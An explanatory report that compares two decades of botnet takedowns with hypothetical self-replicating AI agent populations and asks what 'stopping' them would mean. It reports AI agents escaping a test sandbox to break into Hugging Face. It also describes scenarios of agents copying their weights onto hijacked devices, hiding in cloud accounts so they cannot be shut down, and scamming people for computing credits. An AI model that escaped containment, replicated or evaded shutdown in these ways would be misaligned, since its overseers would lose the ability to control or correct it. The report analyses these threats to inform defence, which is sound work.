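# Botnets and autonomous AI agent populations: does botnet history show how hard rogue AI would be to stop?

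## What is being compared and what counts as stopping it

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that carry out the commands of whoever controls them. Police, courts and technology companies have fought botnets for two decades, and people who ask whether rogue AI could be shut down often point to that fight. They argue that if hijacked cameras and routers are so hard to clear from the internet, AI programs that copy themselves from machine to machine would be even harder. The comparison is a reasonable place to start, but some differences suggest that rogue AI would be harder to stop than botnets have been, and others suggest that it would be easier.

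A September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prompted the recent comparison. Amodei was reacting in part to an incident that July, when AI agents under test at OpenAI got out of a supposedly sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI software platform. (An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can take many steps toward a goal on its own.) He granted that the economic damage was minimal, but worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Vishal Misra, a computing expert at Columbia University, objected in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet has "no central switch to flip and no single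 operating system to compromise". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CBS News that such a swarm would need enormous computing power, and that the advanced chips that supply it are scarce and subject to export restrictions.

### How a botnet works

In an invented example, a man called Marek notices that one brand of home security camera ships with the same password on every unit. He writes a small program that tries this password at random internet addresses. When a camera accepts it, the program installs itself there and starts trying other addresses from the camera. The program is a worm, meaning it copies itself from one computer to the next without human input. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) describes how the real botnet Mirai spread in a similar way in 2016, by scanning the internet and trying default passwords.

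Each infected camera next contacts Marek's command server to get his instructions. This arrangement is simple, but whoever seizes the server cuts Marek off from all his cameras at once. He could avoid this by giving every camera a list of other infected cameras, so that an instruction sent to any one of them passes from camera to camera. This peer-to-peer design is harder to build and slower to use, but it leaves no single machine to seize.

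The orders are where the money comes from. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* lists the common uses of a botnet: sending spam, spreading other malware, and flooding a company with bogus traffic until its services fail. Marek sells floods by the hour. He also rents out the cameras' internet connections as relays, so that his customers' traffic seems to come from ordinary homes. Floods can do damage well beyond their target. Mirai's operators aimed one at Sony's PlayStation Network in 2016 and hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and Amazon, PayPal and Twitter went dark for many users in the United States and Europe, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*

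Marek's business would decline if he left it alone. Owners restart their cameras, which wipes his program from memory until the next infection, the manufacturer changes the password on new units, and a hosting company closes his server. So he rents another server, collects more passwords and rewrites the program for a doorbell with a different processor. In this report, an operator is the person or group that runs a botnet, repairs it and profits from it. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a 2017 study of Mirai, told Engadget that Mirai ran on many kinds of device, but that a person had to at least recompile the malware for each new chip architecture.

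### What an AI agent population would need

An AI agent population is many running copies of AI agents that keep themselves going and can make more copies without human direction. These abilities are usually called "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) used the term for an agent's ability to gather resources, copy itself and cope with unfamiliar obstacles outside the laboratory. They built four simple agents and tested them on 12 relevant tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers could not rule out that near-future agents would do better.

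The term comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and was then called ARC Evals, and others have since adapted it. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes a version from Anthropic that puts more weight on hacking and deception, and that covers whether a model can survive "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". A model could pass such a test and still be stopped quickly once police, network companies and hardware owners acted against it. That qualification matters for the comparison because botnet history shows what happens when these groups do act.

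The population needs a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Whoever has the file can run the model, given the right hardware and software. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the weights of a closed one would have to leave the developer's servers by theft or escape. Running a model to produce output, called inference, takes memory and processing power. Marek's program is tiny and runs on a camera's spare capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* notes that the weights of GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, take up more than a terabyte. A copy of the weights also does nothing until inference software is running on the same system.

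Agents also need access to new machines, which they could hijack, rent or buy, and a way to persist when machines fail or owners restart them. One task in the METR benchmark was to write a script that starts the agent again whenever its machine restarts. Anthropic's October 2026 report on small self-copying models, as Centrum.cz summarises it, describes a five-step cycle that covers most of these needs. The model finds a target, gains the right to run code there, transfers the weights and supporting software, starts inference on the new device, and repeats the cycle from that device. Marek's worm goes through a similar cycle, but its transfer takes moments and starting up is trivial, while for an AI agent both steps take a long time and can fail.

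### Three populations

Who can switch the model off depends on where it runs. The evidence also differs so much from case to case that "rogue AI" is too broad a label.

A self-hosted agent is one whose model runs on hardware that it has hijacked, rented or bought. The most capable self-hosted agents would run on data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which estimates often count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risk, described an agent that contacts a cloud company, finds a way to run on its machines, and then either pays the bill or hides among customers who do not know it is there. "They can't unplug you," he said of the original developer. Thickstun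 answered in the same article that today's most capable models need massive data centres and that very little infrastructure in the world could host them. The two claims are compatible. In Aguirre's scenario, the developer can no longer shut the agent down, but the cloud company still can if it can tell which of its customers' machines to turn off.

Self-hosted agents could also run on cheap household devices such as television boxes, cameras and routers, which are plentiful and badly secured but have little computing power. Each device could run a small model, or several could share a larger one, with each computing part of it. Bailey doubts that "self-replicating" is the right word for the shared arrangement. He told Engadget that a real AI botnet might install only a small coordination tool on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, defenders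 have some reason to look for the source of those instructions, much as they look for a botnet's command server.

A provider-dependent agent sends its queries to a company's model and stops working if the company refuses them. It needs hardly any hardware of its own, so it can act from almost any machine. The company can stop it single-handedly, but only after somebody there identifies the agent's queries. If the agent holds stolen credentials for several accounts, the company has to find all of those accounts.

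Much of the public argument fails to distinguish these cases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI and were running in its own test, and OpenAI could cut off their access to the model. Anthropic's October report, which followed up Amodei's warning, was mainly about household devices. Thickstun's objection concerns models that need a data centre. The conclusions drawn from each case may be correct for that population, but they don't settle the question for the other two.

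### Three meanings of "stopping"

"Stop" is just as vague. It can mean removing every copy, keeping the number of copies down, or preventing serious harm, and Marek's botnet shows how far one of these can happen without the others.

Suppose Marek controls 200,000 cameras. Each day, every 100 infected cameras infect 6 more, while restarts clear 5. If *b* is the number of new infections per infected device per day and *d* is the share that drops out, a botnet that starts with *N* devices has *N*(1 + *b* − *d*)^*t* after *t* days, so Marek's grows by 1 per cent a day. The police then carry out a takedown, a coordinated action by police, courts or companies to disable a botnet. They arrest Marek and redirect his cameras to a sinkhole, a server run by defenders, where the cameras receive no commands and investigators can count them. The floods end that afternoon, so the police have succeeded by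 the standard of preventing harm. But the infected cameras are still scanning, and neither *b* nor *d* has changed. The infection therefore keeps growing, and the next criminal to find the flaw will have more infected cameras to take over.

In another version nobody finds Marek, but internet providers filter the scanning traffic, and every 100 infected cameras now infect only 3 more a day. The botnet shrinks by 2 per cent daily and halves in about five weeks. After six months some 5,000 cameras remain. The providers have held the number down, but Marek can still knock a small hospital's booking site offline. At the same rate, reaching the last camera would take about 20 months from the start, if every owner restarts their camera now and then and no new ones come online.

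Removing every copy is the hardest standard to meet, and cheap smart devices make it harder. In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier said that owners cannot fix many of these devices once a flaw is found, and that the only remedy for a faulty home router is to replace it. Anthropic's researchers, quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, want to harden systems against replicators and also prepare for "a world where they are here to stay", so their advice does not depend on eradication. Among other measures, they propose that internet providers notify customers with infected devices and restrict them to a short list of safe websites, which Engadget says worked well against Mirai. This limits the number of infections and the harm they do, but does not remove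 the infected devices.

The three standards may relate differently for an AI agent population. The force of one of Marek's floods depends on how many cameras take part, so a smaller botnet generally does less harm. A few skilled agents on powerful hardware, however, might still do serious damage. As the computer scientist Moshe Vardi told CBS News, "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". Survivors may also matter more. A forgotten camera can only repeat the method Marek gave it, but a surviving agent that can find new ways into machines might rebuild the population. The claim that rogue AI "cannot be stopped" therefore means little unless the speaker specifies the population and the standard.

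### Where the comparison could mislead

Botnets and AI agent populations differ in at least three ways that affect how hard they are to stop, and it is not obvious in advance whether any of these differences makes AI agents harder or easier to stop than botnets.

A botnet has an operator whom police can arrest and an income they can cut off, and an AI agent population might have neither. But Marek also maintains his botnet, which can't add a second password without him, and a population without human help would have to do all such work itself. It might also need money, and payments leave a trail. Anthropic's researchers mention a model that scams people for computing credits as one form replication could take. The profit motive can also limit the harm a botnet does, because an operator who rents out cameras as relays wants them to keep working and their owners not to notice. Agents with some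 other goal might have no such reason for restraint. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates AI worms that people release on purpose from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and finds that the latter face additional barriers. If someone releases a worm on purpose, police again have a person to arrest, although by then the worm may no longer need its author.

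Hardware may give defenders an advantage, because malware runs on nearly any device while capable models need machines that are harder to find. *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (Global News, 2026) cites sceptics who thought such models were too big to move around efficiently. If only a limited stock of machines can host a population, its hosts are fewer and more valuable, and the companies that control them have good reason to watch them. The advantage shrinks if useful models come to fit on household devices, which nobody monitors, or if the data centre is in a country that will not cooperate. A single hijacked data-centre GPU would also give an agent far more computing power than a camera gave Marek.

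The main question about adaptation is speed. Misra counts the internet's variety of devices as a defence, and it does hinder Marek, who has to do more work for every new type of device. Bailey told Engadget that AI automating this work would be new, although he did not think Anthropic had demonstrated it "in a compelling way". If agents can do it easily, variety protects much less, and botnet history understates the problem because humans did the adapting. But Bailey expects even badly behaved agents to struggle against hardened devices. He also thinks an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to vary its signature and behaviour as some worms already do.

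Adaptability also limits which hardware a population can use, because the models that adapt best tend to be large, and large models need the scarcest machines. Tom's Hardware reports that models small enough for cheap devices cannot yet reliably complete the whole replication process, while the models that can are too big for those devices. A population today would therefore have to trade the number of hosts against the competence of its agents. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that smaller open-weight models are improving quickly. A capable system might lower the hardware requirement further by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one.

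## Takedown records: what arrests and server seizures achieved

A takedown can remove the people who run a botnet, the servers they run it from, or the malware on the infected devices. Most takedowns combine these, but six well-documented cases from 2014 to 2026 differ enough to allow some comparison. They are also relevant to the common claim that botnets end when somebody goes to prison. If that is right, a population of AI agents with nobody to arrest would be much harder to stop than any botnet so far.

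### Seizing servers while the operators stay free

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords from Windows computers. The FBI estimated in 2014 that it had infected between 500,000 and a million of them and caused losses of more than $100 million. The network was peer-to-peer, so police had no single server to seize. In June 2014 American investigators and their foreign partners instead fed false entries into the infected computers' contact lists until the computers were connecting only to a sinkhole. A court order also gave them the backup web addresses that the malware would try if it lost contact with the network. About six weeks later the Justice Department reported that the criminals had lost control of nearly all the active infected computers, and that owners and internet providers had cleaned up 31 per cent of them.

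Prosecutors had charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, as the leader. He stayed in Russia, and a $3 million reward has not led to his arrest. In July 2014, less than six weeks after the takedown, researchers found a new version of the malware in spam emails. It no longer used the peer-to-peer design, and the security company Arbor Networks counted only about 12,000 infected internet addresses over three weeks. Whoever was behind it still had the code but had to start almost from nothing, because they could no longer reach the old machines.

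TrickBot's operators never completely lost contact with their machines. TrickBot had infected more than a million computers since 2016, and ransomware gangs used it to get into company networks. Microsoft obtained a court order against its servers in October 2020, a few weeks before the American elections. Microsoft first identified 69 core servers and disabled 62. The operators added 59 new ones, and Microsoft disabled all but one. By 18 October it had disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94 per cent. The eight still running limited the effect, because an infected computer has to reach only one working server to receive a new list of addresses.

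TrickBot was soon spreading again, and the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 new victims over the following year. In February 2021 American authorities arrested one of its developers, Alla Witte, in Miami, and in October South Korea extradited another, Vladimir Dunaev. TrickBot kept running after both arrests, until its operators switched off the remaining servers themselves in February 2022. By then much of the group had moved on to newer malware and to the ransomware gang Conti.

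### Deleting the malware

Police went further with Emotet, which spread by email and whose operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. According to American court documents, it infected 1.6 million computers in less than ten months. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized several hundred of its servers. German police then used the botnet's update channel to send the infected computers a module that deleted Emotet on 25 April. Ukrainian police identified two people who had kept the servers running, but the leaders stayed free.

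Emotet was gone for almost ten months. In mid-November 2021 researchers noticed that computers infected with TrickBot were downloading a new version of Emotet. Its operators had no infected machines left to rebuild from, so they started again from another gang's botnet. By March 2022 the American network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 new infections, less than a tenth of the earlier figure. In 2024 police were still appealing for information about Emotet's alleged leader, known as "Odd".

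The FBI used a similar method in August 2023 against Qakbot, which had infected about 700,000 computers. It got into the operators' servers, obtained the network's encryption keys, and locked the operators out. It then redirected the infected computers to its own servers, which sent them an uninstaller. The FBI made no arrests. Microsoft saw a small new Qakbot campaign begin on 11 December, 15 weeks later. A Justice Department indictment unsealed in May 2025 accuses a Moscow resident, Rustam Gallyamov, of leading Qakbot. It alleges that after the takedown he and his partners went back to breaking into companies by other means, such as flooding employees with unwanted email and then posing as technicians who could fix the problem.

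American authorities are still deleting malware remotely. In November 2026 they removed Gootloader, which they link to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, from more than 100 servers (Phillips 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*). This was part of a wider action by Europol and nine countries that also hit two other malware networks (Otto 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). It is too early to say whether any of the three will return.

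### Convicting the authors

In December 2017, prosecutors secured guilty pleas from three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, for creating and running the Mirai botnet. Mirai was made up of cameras, video recorders and routers, and had peaked at about 600,000 devices in 2016, according to the 2017 study that Bailey co-wrote.

They had given up the botnet long before they pleaded guilty. Jha posted the source code on a criminal forum on 30 September 2016, probably so that possessing it would no longer point to him. Three weeks later, other people used a variant of it to flood Dyn. One of them, a minor at the time, pleaded guilty in 2020. The three creators of the original botnet helped the FBI with other cases and received probation. Their code is still in use. Clubic's *Kimwolf* (2026) describes Kimwolf, the largest botnet of the past year, as one of its descendants.

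However, free code alone does not make a botnet last. Nokia and Comcast (2026) describe most Mirai offshoots as weekend projects with a few hundred devices that stop operating when their command server goes down. They contrast these with JackSkid, a botnet designed to last, whose development they tracked for five months. The copycats usually lacked someone willing to keep working on the botnet after it broke.

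### Kimwolf

This repair work is unusually well documented for Kimwolf, because several companies were attacking the botnet and publishing what they saw. Kimwolf appeared in October 2025 as an offshoot of an older botnet, Aisuru, and ran mainly on cheap Android TV boxes. Many of these boxes also belonged to residential proxy networks, which relay strangers' traffic through ordinary homes. Kimwolf's operators bought access to the proxies and used it to reach a maintenance port on the boxes that required no password. *Kimwolf Exposed*, from the Chinese security laboratory QiAnXin XLab, estimated in December that the botnet had infected more than 1.8 million devices, and The Hacker News (2026) put the number at over 2 million in January.

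Lumen began discarding traffic to Kimwolf's command servers in October. Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* reports that the operators were back within hours, and that Lumen blocked more than 550 servers in four months, or four to five a day.

The operators also had to defend the web addresses that infected devices used to find those servers. According to QiAnXin XLab, an unknown party took down one of these addresses on 4 December, and on 6 December the laboratory captured a new version of the malware with six new addresses. Another address was taken down on 10 December. By 12 December the operators had moved their server directory to the Ethereum blockchain, along with a message to their pursuers: "we have 100s of servers keep trying LOL!"

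The blockchain directory is a public record where the operators publish the command server's address in disguised form. Each infected device reads the record and decodes the address. When defenders block a server, the operators change the record and every device finds the replacement. No domain company holds the record, so a court has nobody to order to delete it. But the command server still has to run on a real machine, which police can seize and network companies can block. The operators still have to replace servers they lose, though the directory lets them restore the botnet faster.

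Kimwolf's design also ruled out the method that worked on Emotet, because its devices accept orders only from a server that can prove its identity with a digital signature. QiAnXin XLab took over one of the botnet's web addresses and saw as many as 1.83 million internet addresses connect in a day, but without the operators' private key it could not have told those devices to delete anything. When the operators switched to new web addresses, XLab's count fell to about 200,000 a day. The drop meant that XLab could no longer see most of the devices, not that anyone had cleaned them.

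In February 2026 the operators looked for further backups. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a version of the malware that could use a hidden address on the anonymity network Tor if the blockchain lookup failed, which it describes as a direct response to the December takedowns. The operators also tried I2P, a smaller anonymity network. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, they tried to add 700,000 infected devices to I2P, which has perhaps 20,000 members on a normal day, and overloaded it.

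By then the botnet was shrinking for a different reason. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security start-up Synthient, told KrebsOnSecurity that Kimwolf's leaders had driven away some of their more competent developers and had then lost more than 600,000 infected systems through a beginner's mistake. "They don't seem to know what they're doing," he said. This is one account, from a man the alleged operator was harassing, and Synthient had itself weakened Kimwolf in January by publishing the flaw the botnet used to spread. Even so, it is a rare account of a botnet losing some of the people who could repair it while its servers were still running.

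On 19 March, police seized domains and virtual servers belonging to Kimwolf, Aisuru, JackSkid and a fourth botnet, Mossad, which together had hijacked more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* notes that, according to the affidavit, some of Kimwolf's command servers were virtual machines from DigitalOcean, an American hosting company. The Justice Department thanked DigitalOcean, among other firms, for its help. The blockchain directory did not protect the servers from a hosting company that cooperated with the police.

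On the same day, Canadian police searched Jacob Butler's home in Ottawa and took his devices. Alaska Native News' *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet* reproduces the Justice Department's statement that it charged him on 10 April and that Canadian police arrested him in May, when he was 23. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had heard from several sources that the other main suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that Canada has since extradited Butler to the United States. The charge against him, one count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, is still an allegation.

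Craig Labovitz, whose team helped with the takedown, wrote in Nokia's *One year later* (June 2026) that Kimwolf was "no longer active", but that more than 20 smaller botnets had replaced it. Some used the same flaw, and they were competing for the same devices. The typical attack now came from 20,000 to 30,000 devices, down from hundreds of thousands. But the number of devices taking part in floods on a given day had risen over the year from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million, and the smaller botnets together launched at least as many attacks a day as before.

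Figures on the attacks themselves are also mixed. Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites from flood attacks, recorded a peak in overall activity in April, the month after the seizure. But the largest attacks, those above 1 terabit per second, fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare (2026) calls this drop "possibly" an effect of the police action, a sensible caution given the delay after the seizure. The total number of network-level attacks it blocked was about three times that of a year earlier.

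Nokia's account is better evidence than CyberScoop's for what happened after March. CyberScoop contradicted Nokia in August, reporting that Kimwolf was running new code months after the seizure. But its article relies on a Unit 42 report that describes a version found on 3 February, and the server activity traced in that report also ends around then. CyberScoop also notes that nobody knows whether the original group made the new version, and a small group could be running it without Nokia having noticed.

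### Does arrest end a botnet?

The table shows what police or companies did in each case and how long the effect lasted. Kimwolf has two rows because its operators were free during one period and under police pressure during the other.

| Case | Lever used | Time until activity resumed | Operator still free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Takeover of the peer-to-peer network and backup domains | Under 6 weeks, on a far smaller scale | Yes, accused leader in Russia |
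| Mirai, 2017 | Guilty pleas by the three authors | No pause; others had run the code since 2016 | Authors convicted; many copycats free |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Server seizures and blocking | Days | Yes; two members arrested in 2021 |
| Emotet, 2021 | Server seizures, then remote deletion | Almost 10 months | Yes, the leaders |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Server takeover and remote deletion | 15 weeks, on a small scale | Yes, accused leader in Russia |
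| Kimwolf, October 2025 to February 2026 | Blocked servers and web addresses | Hours to 2 days | Yes |
| Kimwolf, from March 2026 | Server seizures, house search, arrest | No confirmed return by June, according to Nokia; rivals already active | Alleged operator arrested in May |

The claim is partly right. Wherever the leaders stayed free and out of reach, some activity resumed, and Kimwolf recovered from every setback until police searched an operator's home. But breaking up GameOver Zeus did not require an arrest. Its operators never regained the original network, even though Bogachev is still free. Kimwolf, too, had apparently stopped before anyone was in custody. Butler remained free for two months after the search, and neither Nokia nor the police report that he rebuilt the botnet. He may have lost the necessary devices and passwords, he may have been frightened, or the botnet may already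 have been failing.

Arrests were also not enough to protect the victims. Strangers were running Mirai's code while its creators went to court, and rivals took over Kimwolf's devices. An arrest does not fix the vulnerable camera or television box, and where the method is public, the next operator can reuse most of the earlier work. Under the three meanings of "stopping", the arrests and seizures sometimes prevented the worst attacks for a time, did little to limit the number of vulnerable devices, and never came close to removing every copy.

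Deleting the malware from infected machines may matter more than the popular claim allows. Police did this to Emotet and Qakbot, and those two botnets had the longest pauses even though their leaders were free. Operators who lose their servers can rent others in an afternoon, but if they also lose their infected machines, they have to infect new ones or borrow someone else's. Two cases are limited evidence, though, and both deletions depended on police being able to send commands through the botnet's own channels.

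The record has other weaknesses. Police and companies usually take several measures at once, so nobody can say how much of Kimwolf's collapse was due to the seizure, the search, the published flaw or the quarrel among its developers. Most of the information also comes from the organisations that did the work. The U.S. Justice Department has reason to present its operations as successes. Lumen, Nokia and Akamai, which all helped against Kimwolf, sell network protection and gain both from a successful takedown and from a threat that remains large. Botnets that faded away unnoticed and takedowns that failed without publicity are probably missing from the record. The Justice Department does concede, in *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*, that services selling flood attacks have continued to proliferate.

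Geography distorts the comparison between arrested and free operators, because police arrest suspects who live in or travel to countries that will arrest or extradite them. The leaders of the Russian groups were also experienced professionals, while Mirai and Kimwolf were allegedly the work of very young men. So a botnet may stay down after an arrest because the person police caught was less able to rebuild it.

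### The operator as weak point and as repairman

A botnet's operator is a weak point because running the botnet leaves traces that can identify him. Investigators connected Butler to Kimwolf through internet addresses, account details, payment records and messages. Krebs had already named him in February, using old email addresses, forum registrations and chat posts. KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) says Butler did little to separate his real identity from his criminal one. A more careful operator would be harder to find but would still have to rent servers and deal with customers.

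The same person also keeps the botnet running. Somebody had to notice that Kimwolf's devices had lost contact, find a hosting company that would take the next server, and get the new address to the devices. Somebody also had to decide that replacing web addresses was not a lasting fix and design the blockchain directory. Moving to a new server took hours, and setting up a full set of new addresses took about two days. The redesign was in use eight days after the first December takedown. Emotet's operators, who had lost nearly everything, needed ten months to recover. These times show how fast people adapt when they have money at stake and already know the system.

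An AI agent population without an operator would have nobody to arrest, which would make it harder to stop than botnet history suggests, but it would also be easier to stop in one respect because nobody would replace its lost servers. Every long-lived botnet in the table had people making repairs. Which effect is larger depends on whether the agents can do the operators' work themselves, a question for the laboratory tests. As a rough standard, they would have to match Kimwolf's operators, who repeatedly replaced lost infrastructure within a day or two while skilled defenders tried to stop them. Botnets such as Conficker, which kept infecting computers after its operators lost control of it, show what can survive without repairs.

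An infected camera is nearly harmless once a server seizure stops its orders, but a self-hosted agent runs its own model and can keep making decisions. If each copy can work alone, defenders have no central server to seize and no channel for sending an uninstaller, so they must find and clear the machines one by one. That is the slowest method used against botnets, though it would be faster if the machines were in a few data centres whose owners cooperated, as DigitalOcean did. If an agent depends on a provider, the company that runs the model can cut it off without a court order or help from foreign police.

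Arresting someone who released the agents on purpose would end only the repairs that person was making. Other people could take over the work if the code were public, as happened with Mirai, which was far simpler software.

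## Measurements of malware left without an operator

Some malware keeps spreading after the people who released it have gone. Such malware is the closest historical case to an AI agent population with no operator to arrest, because it carries on without repairs or new instructions. Researchers have followed two such infections in detail, the Windows worm Conficker and the peer-to-peer botnet Mozi.

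### How Conficker lost its operators

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft issued an emergency patch for a flaw that let attackers run code on a Windows computer over the network, without a password or any action by the user. Conficker, which appeared on 21 November, exploited that flaw. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. A second version, released in late December, also spread through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords. Conficker switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, so an infected computer stopped receiving the software that would have cleaned it.

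Conficker had no fixed command server for police to seize. Each day an infected computer calculated a list of 250 random-looking web addresses and tried to contact them. The operators could calculate the same list and needed to register only one address on it to reach their machines, while defenders had to block all 250 every day. Researchers worked out the formula, and in early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the addresses in advance. Many of those addresses then led to sinkholes.

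The operators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April 2009, spread over more than 100 national and other top-level domains. It also let infected computers pass updates directly to each other. The group had less than three weeks to get registries around the world to block the addresses, and it mostly succeeded. But defenders made two small mistakes in March that let the operators reach part of the botnet, and nearly a million computers moved to the new version.

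In April some of these computers downloaded a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it. According to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, the last version of Conficker removed itself starting on 3 May but left the peer-to-peer network in place. The operators then abandoned the botnet. In 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the fake antivirus business, but by then infections were already falling in most places. Members of the working group told the Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet and their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers.

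### Six years of decline

Cutting off the operators did not stop Conficker, because infected computers kept looking for others to infect. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (*Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, 2015) found that infections in the typical country rose until about the end of 2010, almost two years after the defenders took over the web addresses. They think the growth ended because the worm ran out of vulnerable computers.

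Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries using logs from the Conficker sinkholes, which recorded contacts from infected computers between February 2009 and September 2014. A sinkhole records internet addresses, and one computer can use many. German providers typically gave a customer a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer might keep the same one for months, so a weekly count would have made Germany look much worse than it was. They therefore used the average number of different addresses per hour, divided by the country's number of broadband subscribers. This misses computers that are switched off, but it treats countries more equally. They also discarded the 10% of weekly values that differed most from the surrounding ones. These outliers were mostly the result of sinkhole failures.

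The same difficulty makes headline figures for Conficker's size unreliable. *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm* (Schwartz, 2011) repeats an estimate of 15 million infected computers at the peak. Asghari and colleagues estimate that nearly a million were still infected after six years.

For each country, the researchers fitted a curve that rises to a peak and then falls by a constant percentage each week. The median rate of decline was 0.009 a week, or 37 per cent a year. In the slowest countries the botnet shrank by about 23 per cent a year, and in the fastest by more than half. At the median rate, the number of infections halves in about a year and a half and takes almost ten years to fall by 99 per cent. Nearly seven years after the outbreak, DomainTools reported that more than 700,000 infected internet addresses were still trying to contact Conficker's operators.

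Governments and industry groups in Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands ran national campaigns to speed up the cleanup. The campaigns typically collected data on infected machines, warned their owners through internet providers, and offered help with removal. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in countries with such campaigns. Their test gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about half the time if the campaigns had no effect.

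This is weaker evidence against clean-up campaigns than it sounds. So few countries ran campaigns that the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Staff at the German centre said much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. Finland, which had run a warning system since 2005, had low infection rates throughout. Providers may also have ignored Conficker because it no longer did anything. In that case, the decline was slow partly because people made little effort, and it would overstate the difficulty of removing something dangerous.

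The neglected computers remained vulnerable to other malware. About 15 per cent of the internet addresses that contacted the GameOver Zeus sinkhole in late 2014 also contacted Conficker's, although the overlap fell to 6 per cent when the researchers compared addresses day by day. The normal replacement of old computers removed Conficker only slowly. In many countries it shrank more slowly than the market share of Windows XP and Vista, so its victims were apparently slower than average to upgrade.

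### Mozi, which has not declined

Mozi, a botnet that first appeared in September 2019, infects routers, video recorders and similar devices. Each infected device stores a copy of the malware and can pass it to others, so the botnet needs no central server to spread. In late 2023 either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent an update that shut down the malware on the devices that received it. Many observers called this a complete takedown.

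More than a year later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still counted an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day (*MoZombie*). They recorded infection attempts against internet addresses they controlled and queried infected devices for their lists of other infected devices. Earlier researchers had counted between 10,000 and 20,000 a day in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. The methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but the number also stayed fairly level during the 2025 measurements.

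Nobody seems to be maintaining Mozi. During the measurement period, Mohammed and colleagues saw five variants of the malware and five sets of instructions in circulation, and no new ones appeared. The most common set still has devices report to a website that is offline. The median infection lasted only about 10 hours, yet the total number of infected devices stayed level, so new infections were replacing the lost ones. Some of the "new" infections were probably the same devices after a restart.

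The supply of vulnerable devices can also grow. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani provider jumped from 4 to 1,014. The malware had not changed, and the researchers suspect that somebody had connected a batch of old, insecure devices. A small group of very stable devices holds the network together. These 83 devices, 0.02 per cent of the total, appeared in the contact lists of 71 per cent of the others. Removing them might therefore badly damage the botnet, but the researchers did not try it.

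### What quarantine achieved against Mirai

Conficker and Mozi show what happens when few people try to remove the malware. For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European internet provider that has several million customers to measure a more determined effort. The provider received a daily list of customers with Mirai infections and quarantined their connections. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved websites, and if they tried to visit any other site, they saw a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. They could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done to remove the infection, but after two quarantines within 30 days they had to ask the provider's staff.

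Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned newly reported customers to quarantine with a more clearly written notice, to an email, or to no notice for 14 days. They also followed 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier with its old notice, and two groups on the provider's other networks who received no notice. They counted a customer as clean only if the infection disappeared within 14 days and did not reappear in any of three data sources for another 21 days.

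| Group in Çetin and colleagues | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, improved notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine, old notice (not randomised) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Budget brand, no notice (not randomised) | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
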